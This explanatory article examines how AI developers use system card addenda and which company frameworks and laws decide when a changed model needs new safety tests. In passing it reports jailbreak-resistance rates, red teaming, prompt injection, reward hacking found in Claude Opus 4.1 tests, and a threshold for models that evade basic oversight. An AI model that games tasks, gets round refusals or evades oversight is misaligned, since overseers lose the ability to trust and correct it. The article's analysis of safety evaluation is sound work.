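# System Card Addenda for New Modalities and Features on Released AI Models

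## What is a system card addendum?

A system card is a public document in which an AI developer describes how it tested a model and the product around it for safety, and what safeguards it uses. When the developer later lets the model speak or produce images, or trains a variant for programming, it often publishes a short addendum to the existing card instead of a second full card. In the addendum, the developer reports tests of what has changed and refers readers to the earlier card for the rest.

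OpenAI often uses system card addenda. Anthropic has used them too, and Google DeepMind uses a similar format under another name. The practice avoids a lot of repeated work, but it also means that some safety claims about a new product rest on tests of an older one, which is not always reasonable.

### Model cards and system cards

Model cards came before system cards. On its *Model Cards* site, Google traces the idea to a 2018 research paper from the company and explains it with the example of a program that recognises dog breeds. The program's card might give the type of neural network it uses, the kinds of photo that work best, and whether it can recognise a dog that is half hidden. According to Google's *Explore a model card*, a typical card covers the model's architecture, inputs and outputs, uses and limitations, training hardware and software, and the results of performance and safety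 tests.

*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the system card. Meta argued that risk arises along the whole path from data through model to product, so a document about the model alone leaves out some of the risk. *Blueprints of Trust* repeats a common comparison of the model to an engine, which needs a chassis, wheels and steering before it can take anyone anywhere. In a chatbot, those other parts are the interface, connected tools, filters and monitoring. This matters for addenda because a new feature can greatly change the system around a model while barely changing the model, and a new variant can do the reverse.

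The name of the document depends partly on the company. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, and Sidhpurwala and colleagues count 22 from Meta, for systems such as those that rank posts on Facebook and Instagram. Google DeepMind publishes model cards, which its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes as a source of essential information on limitations, mitigations and safety performance. This information makes up much of what other companies put in a system card. Microsoft publishes Transparency Notes for its Copilot products and also model cards, such as Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2.5 Model Card* for a June 2026 image generator. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists several types of document together, including a system card for GPT-6 Cyber, an addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6 and a model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse.

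*Position* (2026), a paper on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, reports a search for public cards for 14 widely used image and video generators that found none for Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika or Luma. It cautions that a missing card does not prove that safeguards are missing. When an addendum refers back to an earlier card, the reference is only as informative as that card, and cards vary widely. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compares documents from Google, xAI, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic and finds major differences in scope and depth. In its wider set of 100 model cards, technical categories appeared in more than 90 per cent, while safety-critical ones often appeared in fewer than half.

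### What a full card contains

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) give an idea of what a system card usually contains. The first covers the model behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, and the second covers the company's flagship model as of September 2026.

A card normally covers training data. OpenAI's card for GPT-4o lists public web pages, code and mathematics, images, audio and video, and material from partners such as the picture agency Shutterstock, and gives October 2023 as the cut-off. Its card for Astra has one sentence on training data, which mentions diverse datasets and a filtering process that reduces personal information.

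Content-safety tests take up more space. The developer gives the model requests it should refuse or handle with care, and counts how often its responses break policy. OpenAI built one of Astra's main test sets from difficult real conversations and ran it without the outer filters to see how the model itself behaves.

Red teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a system produce harmful output. More than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, red teamed GPT-4o from March to June 2024, and OpenAI turned some of their findings into repeatable tests. For Astra, it also used attacker programs. Half the prompts in each fixed set of attacks came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. This tested whether the model had learned to resist attacks in general or only the ones in its training data.

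The safeguards in a system card make up what developers call the safety stack, the layers around a model that refuse, filter or block harmful requests and outputs. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) shows how these layers act in sequence in the image generator added to ChatGPT in March 2025. The chat model can first refuse to start generating an image. If it proceeds, classifiers (models that sort content into permitted and forbidden kinds) can block the text prompt or an uploaded picture before generation. Further classifiers and a monitoring model then inspect the finished image. OpenAI describes much the same sequence for ChatGPT Images 2.0, a later version. A stack like this combines old and new parts. For example, OpenAI adapted the classifier that looks for photorealistic children in uploaded pictures from an earlier one for Sora, its video generator.

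A full card also includes a conclusion about whether the model poses severe risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems.

All of this is the developer's own account. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, concluded that outsiders cannot reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, partly because they depend on internal test set-ups or on configurations that Anthropic does not offer to the public. It found similar practices in cards from OpenAI and Google. An addendum that relies on an older card may therefore rely on results that outsiders cannot reproduce.

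### Marginal risk, and three kinds of statement

An addendum focuses on marginal risk, which is the risk that a change adds to what the existing system already posed. OpenAI's 2025 addendum on image generation, for example, "describes the marginal risks we've focused on". Its parent model, the already documented model underneath the new feature, is GPT-4o. The change is a new output modality, a modality being a kind of input or output such as text, images, speech or video. OpenAI concentrated mostly on what image generation makes possible, such as altering a photograph of a real person, producing a realistic fake photograph, or drawing a diagram with legible instructions, rather than on what GPT-4o could already do in text. In a footnote, OpenAI says the launch required no severe-risk evaluations beyond those it had already run for GPT-4o.

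System card addenda contain three kinds of statement, which a reader can usually tell apart by which test the developer ran and on which system. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which covers two voice models from July 2026, has examples of each.

A claim is *newly tested* when the developer designed a test for the new modality or feature. For example, OpenAI writes that it "built new evaluations" for how people use voice models, as opposed to text chats.

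A claim is *re-tested* when the developer has measured a property on an earlier system and measures it again on the new one. OpenAI provides a partial example when it compares "the new GPT-Live models to their respective predecessors", the models behind Advanced Voice Mode. The comparison covers familiar categories such as sexual content and self-harm, but it uses new prompts, which OpenAI also ran on the older models.

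An *inherited* claim rests only on tests of the parent model. On biological and chemical risk, OpenAI writes, "The GPT-Live experience inherits the safeguards of those underlying models." The underlying models are the flagship text models that GPT-Live passes more complex work to.

The same card contains another inherited claim, though it doesn't use that word. OpenAI did not test whether GPT-Live could advance AI research, on the grounds that the two models are less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, one of its reasoning models, on several intelligence evaluations. When GPT-Live passes a chemistry question to a flagship model, the component that OpenAI tested still handles it, whereas the argument about AI research relies only on a ranking of models. That argument holds only if GPT-5.5 Thinking was itself below the dangerous level and general intelligence scores rank models correctly for this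 particular danger. Both may well be true, but a reader has to look outside the card to find out.

OpenAI called the GPT-Live document a system card rather than an addendum, so a document's title doesn't reliably show how much of its content comes from earlier work. That share also varies between documents. For GPT-5.1, an update of GPT-5, OpenAI described the safeguards as largely the same as before and published new scores. GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with a setting that uses extra parallel computation to answer. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's results as "strong proxies" for Pro's and tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could matter. Google DeepMind's card for *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Flash, the underlying model, for acceptable uses.

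Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 mostly reports repeated tests. Because of how it had built the update, Anthropic expected the model to behave much like Claude Opus 4, and its policy did not require new severe-risk tests. It voluntarily ran a set of them anyway, along with shortened versions of many earlier safety tests, part of them in English only. Most results matched those for Opus 4. But cooperation with egregious misuse fell by about a quarter in simulated conversations, and the model did slightly worse on some tests of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole in a task instead of solving it. Anthropic would have missed both of these small changes if it had relied on the older results.

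### Content-safety results and capability verdicts

So far "safety claim" has covered two things that have little to do with each other.

A content-safety result measures how often a model produces bad output. OpenAI's usual metric is not_unsafe, the share of test responses that do not break its content policy. Language models grade the responses, according to OpenAI's addendum on sensitive conversations with GPT-5. Anthropic's equivalent is the rate of harmless responses to requests that violate its usage policy. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 98.76 per cent and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.27, so the newer model gave harmful answers to about 12 in 1,000 such requests and the older one to about 27.

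Such scores depend heavily on the questions. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases for both GPT-Live and Astra, and warns in both cards that the scores do not show how often problems occur in ordinary use. The Astra card adds that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because policies, graders and datasets change. Readers therefore cannot apply a figure from the parent's card to the new product, or safely subtract one card's figure from another's. A comparison is meaningful when the developer has run both systems on the same test.

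A capability verdict is a judgement about whether the model could help cause severe harm if somebody got past its refusals. Testers try to find out what the model can do at its best, and above all how much uplift it gives, meaning how much it helps with a harmful task beyond what a person could manage without it. The result is a level on a scale, whereas a content-safety test gives a percentage.

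A model can refuse harmful requests more reliably than its predecessor and still be more dangerous in the wrong hands. OpenAI reports that Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the benchmark of difficult conversations. In the same card, OpenAI names Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. It says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Conversely, an image generator with weak filters may produce many hateful pictures without bringing anyone closer to building a weapon.

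OpenAI rates model capabilities under the Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing models for risks of severe harm and deciding on safeguards. The framework now tracks three categories (biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement). In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4o in four, including persuasion. A model rated High needs specified safeguards before release. Astra is rated Critical, so the framework requires safeguards even for use inside the company.

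Google DeepMind's counterpart, the Frontier Safety Framework, sets Critical Capability Levels, which are thresholds at which a model could pose severe risk without added safeguards. According to a summary by the website ConductAtlas, general release of a model that reaches such a level requires approval from a company governance body and a safety case, which is an assessable argument that the developer has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

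Developers carry over earlier claims about both a model's behavior and its capabilities, and these can fail in different ways. A model that learned to refuse a request in text may not refuse it in speech. A finding that a model knows too little chemistry to help a poisoner seems more likely to hold, since adding a voice doesn't increase the model's knowledge of chemistry, but the ability to draw accurate diagrams might make what it does know more useful. This raises the question of when a test of one system counts as evidence about another.

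## When does a change get an addendum, and when a new card?

OpenAI does not seem to follow a consistent rule. It published a separate system card when GPT-4 gained image input in September 2023, but an addendum when GPT-4o gained image output in March 2025. Later image generators in ChatGPT have their own cards. The first Codex models, which are variants for programming, came with addenda in 2025, but GPT-5.3-Codex came with a full card in 2026. Recent flagship text models have all had full cards. For smaller changes, both the form and the amount of testing vary.

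### The addendum on sensitive conversations

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, to better recognise people in distress and respond to them with care. More than 170 mental health experts helped with the work. OpenAI published the safety scores on 27 October in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), more than three weeks after ChatGPT users got the new version.

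The addendum is three pages long and compares the October version with the one from 15 August. Two of its tests did not exist when the August version launched, so OpenAI ran them on that version retrospectively. The emotional reliance test checks for responses that break OpenAI's rules on unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. The mental health test uses conversations in which the user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania.

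Only 27.3 per cent of the August version's responses on the mental health test were acceptable, against 92.6 per cent for the October version. On emotional reliance, the score rose from 50.7 to 97.6 per cent. Part of this gain may come from the choice of questions, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly. But the August scores also show that the original GPT-5 card missed a serious problem, which OpenAI found a way to measure only after millions of people were already using the model.

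OpenAI also repeated older tests that had little to do with distress. Scores rose in ten of the eleven existing content categories and fell slightly for extremism. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46 to 44 per cent and the rate of made-up answers rose from 49 to 52 per cent. These changes are small, but they would not have appeared in an addendum that covered only sensitive conversations.

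The addendum has no section on severe risk, so the verdicts in the GPT-5 card stood by default. That seems reasonable, since teaching a model to respond better to a person with psychosis is unlikely to teach it much about weapons.

### How the new tests became standard

Sixteen days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) covered two new models in four pages. By then, OpenAI had added the emotional reliance and mental health tests to the baseline checks it runs before a release.

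GPT-5.1 Instant did worse on the tests than the October version of GPT-5 Instant, scoring 88.3 per cent on mental health, down from 94.4, and 94.5 on emotional reliance, down from 98.6. GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning model, scored only 46.6 per cent on mental health, while its successor scored 68.4. The October addendum could not have shown GPT-5 Thinking's weakness because it covered only the default model.

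For the first time in this pair of addenda, OpenAI added results from live use. It ran A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of a model, and estimated how often bad responses occurred. On mental health, GPT-5.1 Instant looked slightly better than its predecessor, the opposite of the offline result. OpenAI had little statistical confidence in the difference, because such responses are rare and the A/B tests were small. The offline tests are also closer to a worst case than to ordinary use, because they mostly use very long conversations in which an older model has already behaved badly.

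Because OpenAI tested both earlier versions of GPT-5 Instant again in November, readers can compare two sets of scores for the same models.

| Test (per cent acceptable) | August version, as scored in October | October version, as scored in October | August version, as scored in November | October version, as scored in November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27.3 | 92.6 | 25.1 | 94.4 |
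| Emotional reliance | 50.7 | 97.6 | 68.8 | 98.6 |
| Self-harm, stated intent | 87.4 | 93.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| Extremism | 93.3 | 92.5 | 92.2 | 97.8 |

The large improvement on mental health remains, but the improvement on self-harm intent disappears and the small decline on extremism becomes a gain. The gap is even wider for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. In the October results, the August version resisted between 92.6 and 96.7 per cent of them, depending on the category, but its single overall score in the November results was 68.3. Both tests draw on StrongReject, a public benchmark, and OpenAI does not explain the difference. A change of a few points in one of these short addenda is therefore weak evidence that a model has become safer or less safe.

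The GPT-5.1 addendum covers severe risk in one paragraph. OpenAI continued to treat the models as High in biology and chemistry. It tested nearly finished versions for cybersecurity and AI self-improvement and concluded that they had no plausible chance of reaching High. It published no scores for these tests, so readers cannot judge how close the models came to High.

In August 2026, new versions of GPT-5.6 replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT. The document for that change, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), introduced tests of how models treat users under 18, and OpenAI used such tests again in the Astra card a month later. So addenda and updates sometimes introduce new tests, as well as borrowing them from full cards.

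### GPT-5.5 Pro: no document of its own

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) also covers GPT-5.5 Pro, which has no card or addendum of its own. It mostly uses the ordinary model's results as proxies for Pro's. The case for doing so is fairly strong for content safety, because both models had the same training in what to refuse. It is weaker for dangerous capabilities, because Pro's extra computation is meant to make the model better at hard problems.

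OpenAI partly accepted this and also ran some of the capability tests on Pro. One test has multiple-choice questions about the practical laboratory knowledge needed to create a biological threat. GPT-5.5 scored below the expert baseline of 80 per cent, and Pro scored 81.67 per cent. On a set of biochemistry tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32 per cent, only 1.35 points above GPT-5.4 Thinking. Pro scored 39.26 per cent, a gain of 8.29 points, which is still far below the 30-point jump that OpenAI had set in advance as the threshold for further investigation.

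The ordinary model was a poor proxy on the laboratory questions, because it and the model it stood in for scored on opposite sides of the expert baseline. This didn't affect the classification, since OpenAI already treated GPT-5.5 as High in biology and chemistry. For a model just below a threshold, the same gap could change the classification.

There is less evidence on cybersecurity. Pro and GPT-5.5 both did slightly better than earlier models on CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can find and exploit real flaws in web applications. OpenAI reasonably skipped a set of professional hacking puzzles for Pro, because GPT-5.5 had already saturated it and the puzzles could no longer separate the two models. But OpenAI's results for attacks on simulated networks also cover only GPT-5.5, which succeeded in 14 of 15 scenarios. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested GPT-5.5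 before release, found that the model kept improving as it was given more tokens (the chunks of text it reads and writes). This suggests that Pro might do better too. In OpenAI's defence, it used high-computation set-ups when it checked whether GPT-5.5 could attack well-protected software, and the model did not produce a complete working exploit.

### Variants and cheaper models in 2026

GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's series of models for biological research. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) is titled as a separate card, but its content is much like an addendum's. OpenAI trained the model from GPT-5.5 on additional life-sciences data and published new results only for biology. It omitted other results on the grounds that the model's other capabilities are comparable to GPT-5.5's and that the model received the same safety training. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI relied on its conclusion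 about GPT-5.5 because the additional data was unrelated to that field.

The argument about AI self-improvement is plausible, but the one about safety training needs more support. OpenAI had trained Rosalind not to refuse advanced biology questions, and restricted access to approved organisations instead. That change might also affect how the model handles harmful requests in other fields, and the card has no scores that would show whether it did. The next version, GPT-Rosalind-6, has an addendum, though its title does not name the parent card.

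GPT-6.1 Terra, whose safety document is an addendum to the Astra card, is a more striking case. Terra is the second cheapest of OpenAI's four model classes, above Luna and below Sol and Astra. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covered Sol, Terra and Luna together as a new family, two weeks after the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) came out for a small group of trusted partners. In September, OpenAI documented GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in an appendix to the Astra card. Terra stayed on the older generation until 26 October, according to the-geek.ru's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.1 Terra*.

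Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that the new Terra reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity and keeps the protections OpenAI built for Astra. This is the best argument for an addendum, because if Terra can do no more damage than Astra and has the same protections, it adds little risk. OpenAI still recommends Astra for the most complex coding tasks, which is consistent with Terra being no more dangerous.

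But Terra is also much cheaper. OpenAI says Terra performs about as well as Astra on one benchmark of professional work, at a tenth of the price per token. Someone who got past the protections could therefore make many more attempts for the same money. An assessment of marginal risk ought to consider this even if Terra has no ability that Astra lacks.

Cheaper models in the same family may also be easier to misuse. In the appendix on GPT-6 Sol and Luna, OpenAI reports how often each model resisted a fixed set of jailbreaks about high-risk biology without the outer filters. Astra resisted 97.3 per cent, Sol 85.8 and Luna 73.8, even though OpenAI used the same types of data and training for all three. If OpenAI had used Astra's score for Luna, readers would have badly overestimated how well the smaller model refuses. Help Net Security mentions good results for Terra against prompt injection,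 in which malicious instructions hidden in other material are meant to divert a model from its task. It also reports that Terra stays within the scope of its task more reliably than GPT-5.6 Terra did.

OpenAI's naming of its GPT-6 Luna documents is confusing. It lists an "Addendum to GPT-6 Luna System Card" for an update of 29 October 2026, although it had introduced the model in the Astra appendix. The same page also lists "GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna: October 2026 update", which is not labelled as a card or an addendum.

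Anthropic has used addenda for both large and small changes. In June 2024, it added one to the Claude 3 model card to cover Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a new model that it presented as more capable than Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model in the original card. Its August 2025 addendum for Claude Opus 4.1 covered a small update.

### Possible rules

The table puts these cases side by side. Lengths are approximate character counts, and 1,000 words come to roughly 6,000 characters.

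| Date | Change | Form and length |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Image input for GPT-4 | Separate card |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Addendum |
| March 2025 | Image output for GPT-4o | Addendum |
| 2025 | First Codex models | Addenda |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Addendum |
| October 2025 | New version of GPT-5 Instant | Addendum, 5,500 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Addendum, 10,200 |
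| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Part of the GPT-5.5 card, 88,000 in all |
| June 2026 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Separate card, 20,000 |
| August 2026 | New versions of GPT-5.6 for ChatGPT | Update, 46,000 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Appendix to the Astra card, 248,000 in all |
| October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra | Addendum to the Astra card |
| October 2026 | Update to GPT-6 Luna | Addendum |
| By November 2026 | GPT-Rosalind-6 | Addendum |
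| By November 2026 | ChatGPT Images 2.6 | Separate card |
| By November 2026 | GPT-Live-1.1 | Separate card |

The kind of change does not explain the choice, since both addenda and new cards cover image features. The size of the change explains little more. GPT-Live-1.1 sounds like a minor revision but has its own card, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a new model and had an addendum. A higher level of risk does not guarantee a separate card either, since GPT-6.1 Terra has a higher level of risk and no separate card.

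A more promising idea is that OpenAI adds a new model to the card that describes the model's safeguards. This fits Terra, which uses Astra's protections, but not GPT-6 Sol and Luna. OpenAI put those two in the Astra card but gave them the safeguards from the GPT-5.6 card because it rates them High, not Critical, in cybersecurity. Whether a change gets an addendum or a new card probably depends mostly on how OpenAI groups and presents its launches.

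As with GPT-Live, the titles are a poor guide to how much new testing OpenAI did. The August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 sounds modest, but it reports results from severe-risk tests that OpenAI ran on the new versions. The full card for GPT-5.5, by contrast, refers readers to the GPT-5 card for its biological safeguards. It also relies largely on the GPT-5.3-Codex card for its account of who might misuse the model in cyberattacks, and how.

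## Which rules decide whether a change needs new tests?

Developers can title a safety document as they like, but written rules cover when to test a changed model again. Some of these rules are company policies, and others come from the European Union, California and New York. They mainly concern severe risks, so they rarely determine whether a new voice feature needs tests for, say, sexual content.

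None of the rules requires new tests just because a model gains a new modality. They differ, for example, when a developer adds image output to a text model without changing its text abilities.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI promised to run evaluations as often as needed to catch any "non-trivial capability change", including any major algorithmic breakthrough and any more than twofold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms). The compute threshold is easy to apply, but a developer can add a modality with far too little extra training to reach it, and the beta had no clause on new features.

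OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, has a different trigger. It applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risk. A Safeguards Report is an internal document on a model's protections and how well they work. A matching Capabilities Report collects the test results. OpenAI gives four examples of what the framework covers:

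- every frontier model that it plans to release
- AI agents, including important internal ones, that are substantially more capable than earlier systems
- a significant change in how it deploys an existing model, if the change makes either report "no longer reasonably applicable"
- small updates, and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones), whose capabilities rise unexpectedly and significantly

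Voice and image output fit best under changes in deployment. OpenAI's examples of such changes include "significant new features", fine-tuning by customers, and the release of a model's weights. The first example does not cover a feature that leaves the old reports applicable, even if the feature is significant to users.

| | December 2023 beta | April 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | Any non-trivial change in capability | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses |
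| New features | No specific clause | Covered if an existing report no longer reasonably applies |
| Tracked categories | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Who decides unclear cases of coverage | No specific rule | The Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides on release | OpenAI's leadership, which the board can overrule | OpenAI's leadership, which the board can overrule |

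OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group from inside the company and can make decisions without the group. So when OpenAI decides that a new feature needs no severe-risk tests, nobody outside the company has to agree.

The rule for small updates is somewhat circular, because it applies when capabilities have risen unexpectedly, and a developer usually has to test a model to discover that. General benchmarks can serve as a quick first check, but they may miss a gain in one dangerous field. In a footnote, OpenAI adds that models it distils, fine-tunes or compresses from a parent below High will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless it has reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. This makes sense for compression, which rarely makes a model more capable, but is less convincing for fine-tuning on specialist data, which is meant to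 make the model better at something.

Test results can also go out of date when the model hasn't changed. OpenAI treats any round of capability testing as a lower bound, because people keep finding better tools and methods for getting results out of a model. If OpenAI adds a feature to a year-old model, it may therefore be relying on a year-old lower bound. OpenAI says it will reassess its evaluations as needed, but the framework doesn't set an expiry date for results.

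The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework seems to be the latest full text. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. That August, the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was rewriting it. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for its newer practices. OpenAI still uses the old levels. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that it rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical in November.

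OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), also from November, describes one safety review when a model moves from research to internal use and another when it moves from internal use to release. This sequence suits new models better than it suits features added to a public model.

### Why the removal of persuasion matters

Persuasion was a tracked category in 2023 but not in 2025. In the beta, it meant the risk that a model's fixed or interactive output would convince people to change their beliefs or act on them. A Medium model was about as persuasive as a typical opinion article or a conversation with a random person. A High model matched a "country-wide change agent", and a Critical one could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI could release a model only if it was at Medium or below with its safeguards in place, so a persuasion score above Medium could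 in principle have stopped a launch.

OpenAI explained that strong persuasion is normally scarce because it takes a lot of human effort, as in a one-to-one conversation with a campaigner or a highly polished podcast. It warned that models could make such content almost free. Both examples rely largely on speech, which a text model cannot produce by itself.

Removing persuasion therefore matters most for voice and video. Neither adds much to a model's knowledge, but a warm voice or realistic footage could well make the same message more convincing. A new kind of output was probably most likely to affect persuasion, and is much less likely to affect the three remaining categories. Since April 2025, the framework has required tests for a voice or video feature only if the feature has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold in one of those three.

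OpenAI now tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm.
- OpenAI can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm was not possible with the tools available in about 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

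OpenAI concluded that persuasion does not meet the criteria, but did not say which ones it fails. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It also pointed to its ban on using its products to manipulate political views, its investigations of influence operations, and its work on standards for showing where media came from.

The blogger Zvi criticized the decision in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objecting that key risk areas were being "downgraded and excluded". Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported it in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, with a headline stating that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

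OpenAI's argument about severity is reasonable. Even a very convincing fake video is unlikely to kill thousands of people, and its effect on an election is hard to separate from other influences on voters. The difficulty of measuring persuasion is a weaker reason, because the beta outlined possible tests, such as whether a model's political articles change more minds than articles by people, and OpenAI did test GPT-4o for persuasion in 2024. The bans and investigations that replaced the old category mostly deal with misuse after release, whereas the category gave OpenAI a reason to measure persuasion beforehand.

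### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 from April 2026, has a more explicit rule for modified models. Google DeepMind carries out what it calls a critical capability assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. For a later version, it repeats the assessment if two conditions both hold:

1. The new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.
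2. Google DeepMind believes that this gain could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

A big improvement is therefore not enough on its own to require new tests. If the earlier model was far below every threshold, a much better version might also be safely below them, and the original reasoning would still hold.

To apply the rule, Google DeepMind makes a quicker check after a round of post-training, the stage that follows a model's main training. It considers the model's origin, size, modality and scores on general benchmarks, and may also run short versions of its dangerous-capability tests. Including modality gives Google DeepMind an explicit reason to consider new image or audio output. The framework does not define "meaningful" or "material" with numbers, and an internal governance body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

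Version 3.1 also added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which are lower than the CCLs and cover significant but not severe risks. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A model reaches it by giving people with low or medium resources enough uplift to create a material risk of an attack with significant harm. The other covers models that have situational awareness and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind cannot rule out a serious loss of human control. Models at either a TCL or a CCL need an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards, and those at a CCL also need a safety case.

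The new levels make the rule on modified models somewhat stricter. If a model is just below the TCL for biological threats, a small improvement could take it past that level and undermine the argument that its risks were acceptable, even though it would still be far below the CCL. Cybersecurity and manipulation do not have TCLs yet.

Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind still has a threshold for harmful manipulation, although it calls the threshold exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations "over the course of interactions with the model", with severe harm as a likely result. This would cover a voice assistant that manipulates its users, but probably not a fake video, because most people who watch the video never interact with the model that made it.

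### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable general-purpose models. Developers that sign it describe their risk assessments in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

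A developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary of how it complies, gives three examples of when this might happen: further training materially changes the model's capabilities, the way the model is used or integrated into OpenAI's products materially increases risk, or a serious incident occurs. If the developer's own change triggers the update, the Code requires the developer to finish the new assessment and the report before making the change available.

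For its most capable models, a developer must also update the report every six months, with a few exceptions. One applies to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A developer can claim this status for a particular risk as follows:

1. **Choose a safe reference model.** This model must either have reached the market before the EU published the chapter, or have passed the chapter's full risk assessment, with its Model Report already at the AI Office. The developer must know enough about how the reference model works and what safeguards it has, and must have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.
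2. **Compare the ways in which harm could occur.** The developer must not reasonably foresee a materially different risk scenario for the new model.
3. **Compare scores.** On relevant, up-to-date and fairly quick benchmarks, the new model must score no higher than the reference model. The developer can ignore small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
4. **Look for other differences.** The developer must know of no difference in the model's design, capabilities, behavioural tendencies, access to tools or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk.
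5. **Allow for uncertainty.** The developer must leave a wide enough safety margin for gaps in its information and errors in its measurements.

The developer makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk. The Code names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A new model might be similarly safe for cyber offence but not for manipulation. If it is similarly safe for one risk, the developer can skip independent outside testing for that risk. The developer can use the exception from six-monthly updates only if the model is similarly safe for all systemic risks.

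Of all these rules, this one comes closest to a public standard for inherited claims. It requires the developer to take new measurements and consider harms that the old tests might have missed. If the reference model later loses its safe status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped. The rule's weakness is that older models can serve as references without having passed the Code's own assessment.

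The Code covers manipulation, but OpenAI does not rely much on testing for it before release. OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and says measures such as monitoring after release may be the best way to handle these risks. So a new voice or video feature could fall under the Code's manipulation rules without getting a new persuasion test.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes fine-tuning and other later modifications, so a variant of a frontier model is also a frontier model, even if it needed little extra training.

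A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. A large developer, with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. The law therefore requires a report but largely leaves the choice of tests to the framework each large developer must write and follow.

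SB 53 does not define "substantially modified" either. It requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification is big enough to require a new report. OpenAI's designated framework under the law, the Frontier Governance Framework, has no criteria for this decision. The nearest passage says that OpenAI may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. Google DeepMind's two conditions are closer to a usable definition.

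New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that required large developers to review their safety protocols every year in light of changes in their models' capabilities. The state amended the act in 2026 to follow California's law closely. The amended act takes effect in 2027 and has much the same trigger as California's for new and substantially modified frontier models, so developers can probably use the same definition of "substantially modified" in both states.

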